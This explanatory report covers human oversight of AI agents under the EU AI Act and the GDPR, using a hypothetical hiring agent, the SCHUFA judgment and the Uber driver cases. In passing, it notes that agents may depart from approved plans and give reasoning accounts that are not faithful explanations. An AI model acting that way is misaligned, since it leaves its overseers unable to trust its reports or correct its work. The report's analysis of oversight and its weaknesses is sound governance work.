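# Human oversight requirements in law and the review of AI agents' work

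## At which points can a person oversee an agent's work?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that at least one person supervises an AI system, usually with the authority to influence how the system runs or what effects it has. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition, and several laws require something like it. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions about people based solely on automated processing.

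Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the usual models of oversight come from systems with identifiable moments for a person to step in. For example, a program computes a credit score, and a bank clerk looks at it before deciding on the loan. AI agents instead produce a stream of small actions, and organisations that use them increasingly let the agent run and ask a person to approve the finished result. The value of that approval depends on what the person can see and change at that moment, and on what people arranged before the agent started.

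### How an agent carries out a task

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as code, email or databases. Each action it takes through a tool is called a tool call. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an explainer by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. In its example, an employee asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. If the employer's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

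A task like this has five stages: a person gives an instruction, the agent forms a plan, it makes tool calls, it delivers a result, and the result is released. Release means that the result starts to affect people or systems outside the agent's own workspace. In practice the stages overlap, because the agent revises its plan as it works and a single tool call can release something long before there is a final result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

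Suppose a company uses an agent to shortlist candidates from 400 applications. The agent reads every application, searches the web for information about each candidate, scores them all, drafts 380 rejections and gives a manager a shortlist of 20 to approve. Even with only one file read and one search per candidate, plus the letters, this takes more than 1,100 tool calls. Firms already sell similar products. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes recruitment agents from the software company X0PA, which keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection.

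### Six points at which a person can act

A person can set permissions before the agent starts, deciding which tools it may use and on what terms. Users of Anthropic's apps can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, they can let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. One of the 17 software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), all of whom use agents, described keeping a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete.

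A person who sets an agent's permissions sees the job description but none of the work, so they have to guess what might go wrong. They can prevent almost any action by making it impossible for the agent to take, but only if the system itself enforces the limit. IMDA advises blocking a tool outright rather than instructing the agent not to use it, especially for riskier actions. One of its case studies is a payroll agent at the Hong Kong firm Terminal 3. Each month, the human-resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may access and the maximum bank transfer, and the hardware blocks everything else. The hiring company could set a much simpler limit by letting its agent draft letters but not send them.

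At **plan approval**, the agent lays out its intended steps and waits for a person to review them. In the Plan Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the user can edit the whole plan before the agent acts. The plan shows the method, but the details do not exist yet. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in the values the agent later passes to a tool. The hiring manager could remove the web search at this stage, but she could not foresee that the agent would confuse two people with the same name.

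An agent might not follow its plan, even if the plan is good. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed nonetheless treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and judged the output by it.

**Per-action approval.** The software pauses a single tool call, shows the reviewer its context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) calls this sequence a review episode. The reviewer can stop the action before it has any effect. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which can read files without approval but by default needs it to edit them or run commands. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects.

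Zhu and Cai note that an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. A manager with 1,100 requests to review would probably stop reading well before the end. Baum and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if reviewers never tired. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. If the owner really reviewed each message, she would again be making every decision individually, which she delegated the work to avoid. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and calls approval of each action impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions.

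Designers make the agent ask a person only in certain cases. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists typical triggers, such as sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence. This saves the reviewer's attention, but oversight then depends on the triggers firing when they should.

A person can **monitor the agent as it works** by watching its log or screen, and can pause it, redirect it or take over. They often also see the agent's running account of its reasons, which IMDA warns may not be a faithful explanation. They can change whatever the agent has not yet done.

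An agent that needs approval waits until a person acts, while a monitored agent continues unless a person stops it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes this difference by calling an approval requirement a gate and a power of veto a switch. A distracted monitor therefore lets errors through, whereas a distracted approver causes a delay. Correcting an agent mid-run can also fail. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that it did not get the agent back on track, and that he or she had to stop the agent, rewrite the instruction and start again.

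An agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. Anthropic counts these requests as a kind of oversight but concedes that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

In **final approval**, or end-of-task sign-off, a person accepts or rejects the agent's work after the task is finished. The person sees the result and however much of the history the interface displays. The hiring manager sees 20 names, perhaps with scores and reasons. The other 380 candidates and the pages the agent read about them may be a click away, or not available at all. She can accept the list, edit it or send it back. Developers complained to Dhanorkar and colleagues that when work is sent back, the agent may alter parts that were fine, so the reviewer has to check everything again.

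**An audit after release** takes place days or months later, when someone goes through the logs. An auditor can see more than anyone else in the chain, including patterns across many runs and the consequences that followed. An audit of the hiring agent might show that it marks down people with unusual career paths, a problem X0PA trains its own users to watch for. By then the company cannot prevent the damage, but it can repair some of it, for instance by reopening an application. It can also use the findings to change the next run. Baum and colleagues base their proposal on this feedback, with people writing rules and escalation conditions in advance, inspecting what the agent did under them, and revising the rules.

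### Final approval before and after outside effects

Final approval covers two quite different situations, and the screen in front of the reviewer may look the same in both.

Suppose the hiring agent leaves its 380 rejection letters in a drafts folder. The manager reviews the shortlist on Friday, and nothing goes out until she has signed, so she can still move a rejected candidate to the shortlist. If the agent instead sends each rejection as soon as a score falls below a cut-off, the manager receives her 20 names afterwards. Her signature still decides whom the company invites, but she can't stop any of the 380 rejections. Zhu and Cai describe asking a person after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

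Baum and Laux distinguish the two versions of oversight by whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, not by how much time has passed. A weekly batch review still controls individual decisions if they wait for it, whereas a review ten seconds after the agent sends an email cannot stop it.

The test has to be applied to each effect separately, because a single task can pass it for some effects and fail it for others. Even in the first version of the company, the agent ran its web searches before anyone reviewed its work, and if it searched for candidates' names, it had already sent them to an outside search engine. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends biasing agents towards steps that can still be stopped or undone: drafts, dry runs, deletion into a recycle bin, and execution in stages. Each of these delays the release of effects, so the person giving final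 approval can prevent more of them.

### Effective and nominal oversight

A person with a role in the process has an opportunity to oversee it. Oversight is effective if the person can understand what the system did, notice what is wrong and change the outcome in time. It is nominal if the person's step formally exists but is unlikely to change the outcome.

Whether a person effectively oversees an agent's work depends on what they would do with a bad result. Neither the workflow diagram nor the record of decisions can establish this. A workflow may require a manager's signature, but the requirement provides no check if the manager signs whatever arrives. A monitor who has not intervened all year may be doing the job perfectly, provided that, in Baum and Laux's terms, a defective output would have met with intervention. An unbroken row of approvals is therefore consistent with both effective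 and ineffective oversight.

Sterz and colleagues start from the premise that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

*Causal power* means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only observe lacks it, as does someone who has only what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that others in the workplace disregard by default. A button that halts an entire production line does give its holder causal power, even if they are reluctant to press it, because an unattractive option is still a real one. In the second version of the hiring company, the manager has causal power over 20 outcomes but not over the 380 rejections.

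*Epistemic access* is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. The manager does not need to understand the model's internals, but if she sees only the 20 winners, she cannot notice a strong candidate whom the agent misread. Showing reviewers more information does not necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer, found that people reading a verbose step-by-step display missed small but consequential errors.

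*Self-control* means that the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. In the paper's example, someone supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Approving hundreds of an agent's routine requests in a day may have a similar effect.

*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. The extreme case in the paper is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. An ordinary role conflict is more likely. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must guard against unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper. The manager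 with the shortlist of 20 could easily be in that position.

The paper also requires the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so it describes an effective overseer as a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. It presents this as one workable account among several possible ones, and it treats effectiveness as a matter of degree. A reviewer can have good access to the facts but little power to act on them, or the reverse. Oversight called simply "effective" is effective enough for its context, but the paper doesn't specify how much is enough.

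## What does the EU AI Act require, and of which agents?

The EU AI Act's oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. These include agents that shortlist job applicants or assess borrowers, but not most agents that write code or do office work. The duties do not yet apply to any agent. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

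The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the hiring company from the earlier example buys its agent from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the company is the deployer. A company that builds a hiring agent for its own use is both. The Act also applies to providers and deployers based outside the EU if the agent's output is meant for use inside it. Someone who uses an agent for purely private purposes has no deployer duties.

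### Which agents are high-risk?

Article 6 contains two routes into the high-risk class. One runs through product-safety law and the other through a list of uses.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Those laws cover medical devices, so an agent that adjusts an insulin pump's dose would probably qualify.

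The July amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. Under one new rule, shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that serves only user assistance, convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component. This exclusion does not apply if a malfunction would endanger health and safety. A help agent that explains the pump's menus would therefore normally be outside the class, but not if a wrong answer could lead a patient to overdose.

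According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must add requirements matching the AI Act's to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, will then apply to AI-controlled machines only through that law. For other product-based systems, the Commission may limit specific duties, including those in Article 14, where product law already protects people equally well.

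The list of uses, in Article 6(2) and Annex III, matters more for software agents. It names particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment uses include decisions on promotion and dismissal, as well as recruitment and selection, in particular filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The essential services uses include assessing an individual's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud.

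An agent's job therefore decides its class, regardless of how capable or autonomous the agent is. A simple tool that scores loan applicants is high-risk, but a coding agent that can delete a company's main database is not, unless Annex III describes its work. An agent that files travel receipts is not high-risk either, but it would become so if the employer also had it rank staff by performance.

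When the Commission considers adding uses to Annex III, Article 7 requires it to take into account how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. But the Commission may only add uses within the eight existing areas, so it could not add coding agents in general this way.

### How the Commission reads the classification rules

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, make general office agents more likely to count as high-risk than Annex III suggests. Classification depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If a provider markets an agent for almost any task, as many do, and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission counts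 those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where the system can do such work and the provider could foresee that use. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples show the agent sorting CVs.

Most office agents therefore fall outside the high-risk class only if their providers clearly exclude high-risk uses. An assistant advertised to every department, including human resources, could be high-risk even if nearly all customers use it for calendars and expenses.

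Suppose instead that the provider has clearly excluded hiring, and the company has the agent shortlist candidates anyway. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The company would then have to meet Article 14's design requirements for an agent it did not build. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

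A company relying on final approval might also argue that a person makes the actual decision and the agent merely advises. In the Commission's reading, set out in the draft, human involvement does not remove high-risk status. The text of the Act supports this reading, because Article 14 warns of over-reliance particularly with systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. That warning would make little sense if having a human decision-maker took such systems out of the high-risk class. The company must therefore comply with Article 14 even if the hiring manager signs off, though the signature may help it do so.

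A company also cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. The Commission assesses linked agents together if they serve one high-risk purpose. For example, if one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, another searches the web and a third ranks the candidates, the first agent is part of a system for selecting people, even though it may look like a clerical tool.

These guidelines are not final. Article 6 required the Commission to provide them by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft in May. The compliance-software company Secure Privacy reports that the consultation was extended to 23 July and that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In September 2026, the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the web version of the guidelines' general part, still referred to "draft Guidelines".

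Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still calls the draft a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach, and expects national authorities to follow that approach. A provider can disagree with the draft but would need a good argument.

### Exemptions and "proper human review"

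Under Article 6(3), a system with a use on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption is available to a system that does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of something a person has already done
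- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from those patterns
- prepares an assessment that someone else will make

The Commission's draft gives the examples of classifying documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm. None of these tasks involves judging an individual case.

The exemption for detecting patterns applies only if the system is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment "without proper human review". The Act does not define "proper". In an example from its recitals, a teacher has already graded her pupils, and the software looks for grades that depart from her usual pattern. Someone has to review the matter properly before a grade changes.

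Final approval reverses this order, with the agent judging first and the person checking afterwards. The manager who receives a shortlist of 20 did not assess the 400 candidates before the agent did, so her review, however careful, does not bring the agent within this exemption.

A hiring agent would usually also fail to qualify for an exemption because it profiles people, and a system on the list that does so is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work or economic situation. Scoring candidates and rating borrowers both fit this definition. An agent that only converted the 400 applications to a common format might qualify for an exemption, but if its output went straight to a ranking agent, the Commission would look at the two together.

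A provider that relies on an exemption must document its assessment before it markets the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the requirement to register.

### What Article 14 requires

The omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows. Most of the requirements in the article's five paragraphs apply to the provider.

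**Paragraph 1** requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The requirement applies to the product, so a firm that sells an agent nobody could oversee breaches it even if no customer has come to harm. A well-designed agent can satisfy it even if a customer's reviewer signs everything unread. A hiring agent is in use while it reads, searches and scores, as well as when it presents the shortlist. The paragraph does not specify how much of that time a person must spend watching.

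**Paragraph 2** of Article 14 sets the aim of human oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the intended use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, especially where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. This aim is narrower than what a company usually wants from a reviewer. A manager serves it by noticing that the agent has marked down every candidate who took parental leave, but not by sending back a shortlist because the covering note is badly written.

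**Paragraph 3** requires oversight measures that match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use, so an agent that acts on its own for longer needs stronger oversight, all else being equal. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the hiring example, a built-in measure might be a lock that keeps rejection letters in the drafts folder until the manager has signed. A measure for the deployer might be a rule that a recruiter rereads a sample of the rejected applications. Under Article 13, the provider must describe the oversight measures in its instructions for use.

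**Paragraph 4** lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. The whole list is qualified by "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system has to offer every ability to the same degree.

- (a) They can understand what the system is capable of and where its limits lie, and can monitor its operation, including to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance. The hiring manager would need to know, for instance, that the agent sometimes confuses people who share a name.
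- (b) They remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs.
- (c) They can interpret the output correctly. A score of 82 is of little use to a manager who does not know whether it measures experience, similarity to current staff or something else.
- (d) They can decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. The manager could drop the shortlist and read the applications herself, or move a rejected candidate back onto it.
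- (e) They can intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For an agent this takes more than cutting the power. If someone stops the hiring agent after it has sent 190 of 380 letters, the company needs to know which candidates have heard from it.

These abilities overlap considerably with the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose. Points (a) and (c) concern what the overseer knows, while (d) and (e) concern what she can change. Point (b) only partly covers self-control, since someone can be aware of automation bias and still be too tired to resist it. Unlike Sterz and colleagues, Article 14 does not require the overseer to intend to reduce the risks. It also sets no minimum catch rate and no limit on how many cases one person may review.

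**Paragraph 5** applies only to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

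This is the only part of Article 14 that requires a specific form of approval before action is taken. For hiring and credit, the EU's legislators chose instead to require that the people overseeing a system have certain abilities, and let providers and deployers decide when in the process those people use them.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that assigned oversight to an intern who dared not contradict the head of department would not meet the authority requirement. "Support" could plausibly include enough working time, but the article does not mention time or workload.

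The deployer is free to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the measures the provider indicates. For example, the provider can prescribe a review of rejected candidates, but the deployer decides which recruiter does it and when.

Deployers must also monitor the system according to the instructions. If they have reason to think that its use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A deployer that only looks at finished results can easily miss some risks. For example, the hiring company might approve good shortlists for a year without learning that the agent rejects nearly everyone over 55.

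Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If a system on the Annex III list makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system. The deployer would therefore have to tell the 400 applicants about the agent, even though a manager approves the shortlist.

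Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight. A bank that uses an agent to assess individuals' credit would have to write this description, but an ordinary private employer that uses an agent for hiring would not.

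### Logs

A reviewer or auditor can only reconstruct an agent's work if the system has recorded it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer under Article 26. Provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

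Article 12 lists specific log contents only for biometric identification, including the times of each use, the database searched and the identity of the people who verified the match. For everything else, the provider has to work out which events are relevant, and the article does not mention tool calls. Suppose the hiring agent reads a web page about someone with the same name as a candidate and lowers the candidate's score. A record of each page the agent opened could reveal this mistake, but a log containing only final scores could not, so it is hard to see how such a log would meet the article's purposes.

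The provider must explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 12 does not require the person who approves the work to open them, so logging alone does not ensure that this person sees the information.

### Fines

Breaches of these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two. Article 99 lists the deployer's duties under Article 26 directly. It covers failures under Articles 12 and 14 indirectly, by listing Article 16, which obliges providers to ensure that their systems meet those requirements.

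The maximum fine for a large company with a turnover of €2 billion is 3 per cent of that turnover, or €60 million. A firm with 100 employees and a turnover of €20 million counts as small or medium-sized, so its fine is capped at 3 per cent, or €600,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider, among other things, the gravity and duration of the breach, how many people it affected, and whether it was intentional or negligent. Each Member State decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

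Different authorities may supervise an agent's provider and its deployer. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules. The omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. Exceptions include sectors that have their own supervisor. The AI Office could therefore supervise a model developer that sells an agent under its own name, while national authorities supervise the customers that deploy it.

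### When the duties start to apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. The original dates for high-risk systems were 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The omnibus text, from the European Parliament and Council, moves these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the text was published on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force three days later, so the new dates became law before the original August 2026 deadline.

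The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the classification rules in Article 6, the requirements in Articles 12 and 14, and the deployer's duties in Article 26. Authorities have no legal basis today to fine a company for breaching these articles, even though the Act's general rules on penalties already apply.

Sources from before the summer of 2026 often present these duties as imminent or already binding. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advised companies to plan for 2 August 2026 unless the EU formally amended the law. That was reasonable at the time, but the EU has since amended the law, so any checklist for high-risk systems that still gives the August date needs updating.

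The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards, official guidance and the national enforcement authorities were late. According to the recitals, keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification. The drawback is that a person rejected by a hiring agent cannot rely on Article 14 for 16 more months.

Some agents will be exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. Under Article 111, a system already on the market before a cut-off date does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. Under the omnibus recitals, one lawfully marketed unit is enough to extend this exemption to later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Agent providers often replace the underlying language model while keeping the product's name, and the recital does not settle whether that counts as a significant change.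 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Other parts of the Act already apply to ordinary agents. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the postponement does not cover the transparency duties for AI systems that interact directly with people. A provider of a customer-service agent must design it so that customers know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. The omnibus softened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

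### Standards and guidance on oversight

Article 14 is general enough that most companies will look for something more detailed to follow. The EU usually provides that detail through a harmonised standard, a technical document from the European standards bodies. Once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. No such standard is in place yet for human oversight.

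The draft prEN 18229-1 once covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to a listing by the Serbian standards institute ISS, and older sources usually name it as the future standard on human oversight. The European bodies have since divided the work, and the May 2026 draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is titled "Part 1: Logging". ISS reports that a 12-week ballot on this draft opened on 28 May. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) connects the draft to Article 12 and notes that it was not final in June.

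The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, became a separate project in March 2026. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published it on 7 August for comment until 7 October 2026. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover the time available to react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and overload.

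The draft also has a section on testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. If the final standard keeps that section, a provider that follows it may have to examine how reviewers behave when using its system, and a warning in the manual might not be enough. The heading "retrospective review" indicates that the drafters see a place for checking after the fact, but it doesn't show which systems that would be enough for.

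The draft might become a standard quickly, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for their AI standards that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it receives a positive result at the enquiry stage. They would address any remaining comments in the next version. Even so, providers would have no presumption of conformity until the standard's reference appeared in the Official Journal.

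The European Commission has not issued guidelines on Article 14. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk, and in them the Commission announces further guidelines to help companies comply with the requirements. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guide to the article.

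## What do data-protection law and the courts count as real human involvement?

A candidate rejected by an AI hiring agent cannot yet rely on Article 14 of the AI Act, but may be able to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which has restricted solely automated decisions since May 2018. Article 22 covers these decisions whether or not the system is high-risk or uses AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists recruitment agents that rank candidates and draft rejection emails as falling under both laws.

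The duty falls on the controller, the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In the hiring example, this is normally the company that uses the agent.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) set out three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have an effect of that kind. Although the article is worded as a right, the court reads it as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody objects.

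The main guidance on these conditions is WP251, a set of guidelines by the European data-protection regulators. It gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects. Decisions that deny someone a job opportunity, or affect their access to credit, health services or education, could be similarly significant. Most of what coding and office agents do has no such effect on anyone.

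Article 22 can still cover agents that are exempt from the high-risk rules, such as those that detect financial fraud. An agent that closes a customer's account over suspected fraud ends a contract, which is a legal effect.

A controller may make solely automated decisions only if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data. WP251 interprets necessity narrowly. In its example, a business receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically find suitable candidates without an automatic first sift. The company with 400 applications would have a weaker case, because a recruiter spending three minutes on each could read them all in 20 hours.

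Human involvement can matter before or after a decision. If a person is really involved beforehand, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Final approval by a person comes at this stage. If software decides alone under the contract or consent exception, the person affected can afterwards demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A company that adds an appeals desk for people its agent has rejected still needs one of the three exceptions for the rejection itself.

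The standard for the later review is similar. In an older post on the GDPR, the UK regulator (the ICO) quotes European guidance that the reviewer needs "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

### The regulators' test

WP251 states that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still "solely" automated, even though a literal reading of that word would exempt any decision in which a person pressed a button.

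Under the WP251 guidelines, oversight of the decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines contrast two loan applications. In the first, an algorithm decides and the system delivers the answer automatically. In the second, a person decides based on an automatically produced profile. Only the first decision is solely automated, provided the person in the second actually makes an assessment. Elsewhere, the guidelines describe someone who reviews a machine's recommendation and considers other factors before deciding.

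A manager who gives final approval after seeing only 20 names with the agent's scores and reasons has no "other factors" to weigh. To consider all the relevant data, she would presumably need at least the applications.

She would also need to consider the 380 candidates who were turned down, because they are the people Article 22 chiefly protects here. Her signature on the shortlist is a decision about only the other 20. If the agent sends rejection letters as soon as a score falls below the cut-off, no person is involved in those rejections, and the GDPR's recitals give recruiting without human intervention as an example of what the article covers. If the letters wait for her signature but she never opens a rejected application, she has the power to change each outcome but doesn't use it. Under WP251, that looks much closer to a token gesture than to an assessment.

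National regulators have tried to make the test more concrete. Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, says in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that participation must be active and have a certain relevance and capacity. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises the resulting criteria in *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*. The first is competence, or whether the person's authority or assigned task allows them to modify the decision. The Dutch regulator was still asking for views in 2025, and concedes in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful.

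WP251 also tells controllers to record the degree and stage of human involvement in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. For an agent, this means the company has to decide how a person will be involved, and write it down, before deployment.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics.

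OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only sent information to its business partners, who made the actual decisions. Hesse's data-protection authority took no action against SCHUFA. OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and the court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

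In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court found that all three conditions were met. "Decision" is a broad concept that can include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. On the effect, the German court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The score therefore played a determining role, even though a bank formally made the decision.

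The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA. OQ would then be unable to demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it generally does not have the information.

Any company that relies on final human approval can argue, much as SCHUFA did, that the software only advises and a person decides. Under the judgment, this defence depends on how the advice is used in practice. If the decision-maker follows the score nearly every time, the score does not count as mere preparation.

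How far the reasoning extends to agents is less certain. The court stressed that three parties were involved, and a supplier that scores candidates and sends the results to employers is in a similar position to SCHUFA. An employer that runs its own agent is not, because it can obtain the information the candidate needs and cannot point to another company. The argument about a gap in protection is therefore weaker for in-house agents, though the broad concept of a decision applies to them equally. The judgment also gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The court did not examine how carefully bank staff read the files, because it took the finding about refusals from the German court.

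The practical risk for the hiring manager is that she accepts a long run of shortlists unchanged. Her company could reply that the agent chose well and that she checked its choices, but it would then need evidence that she did. Uber faced this problem in Amsterdam.

### Uber and Ola: what the staff actually did

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One dealt with four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud.

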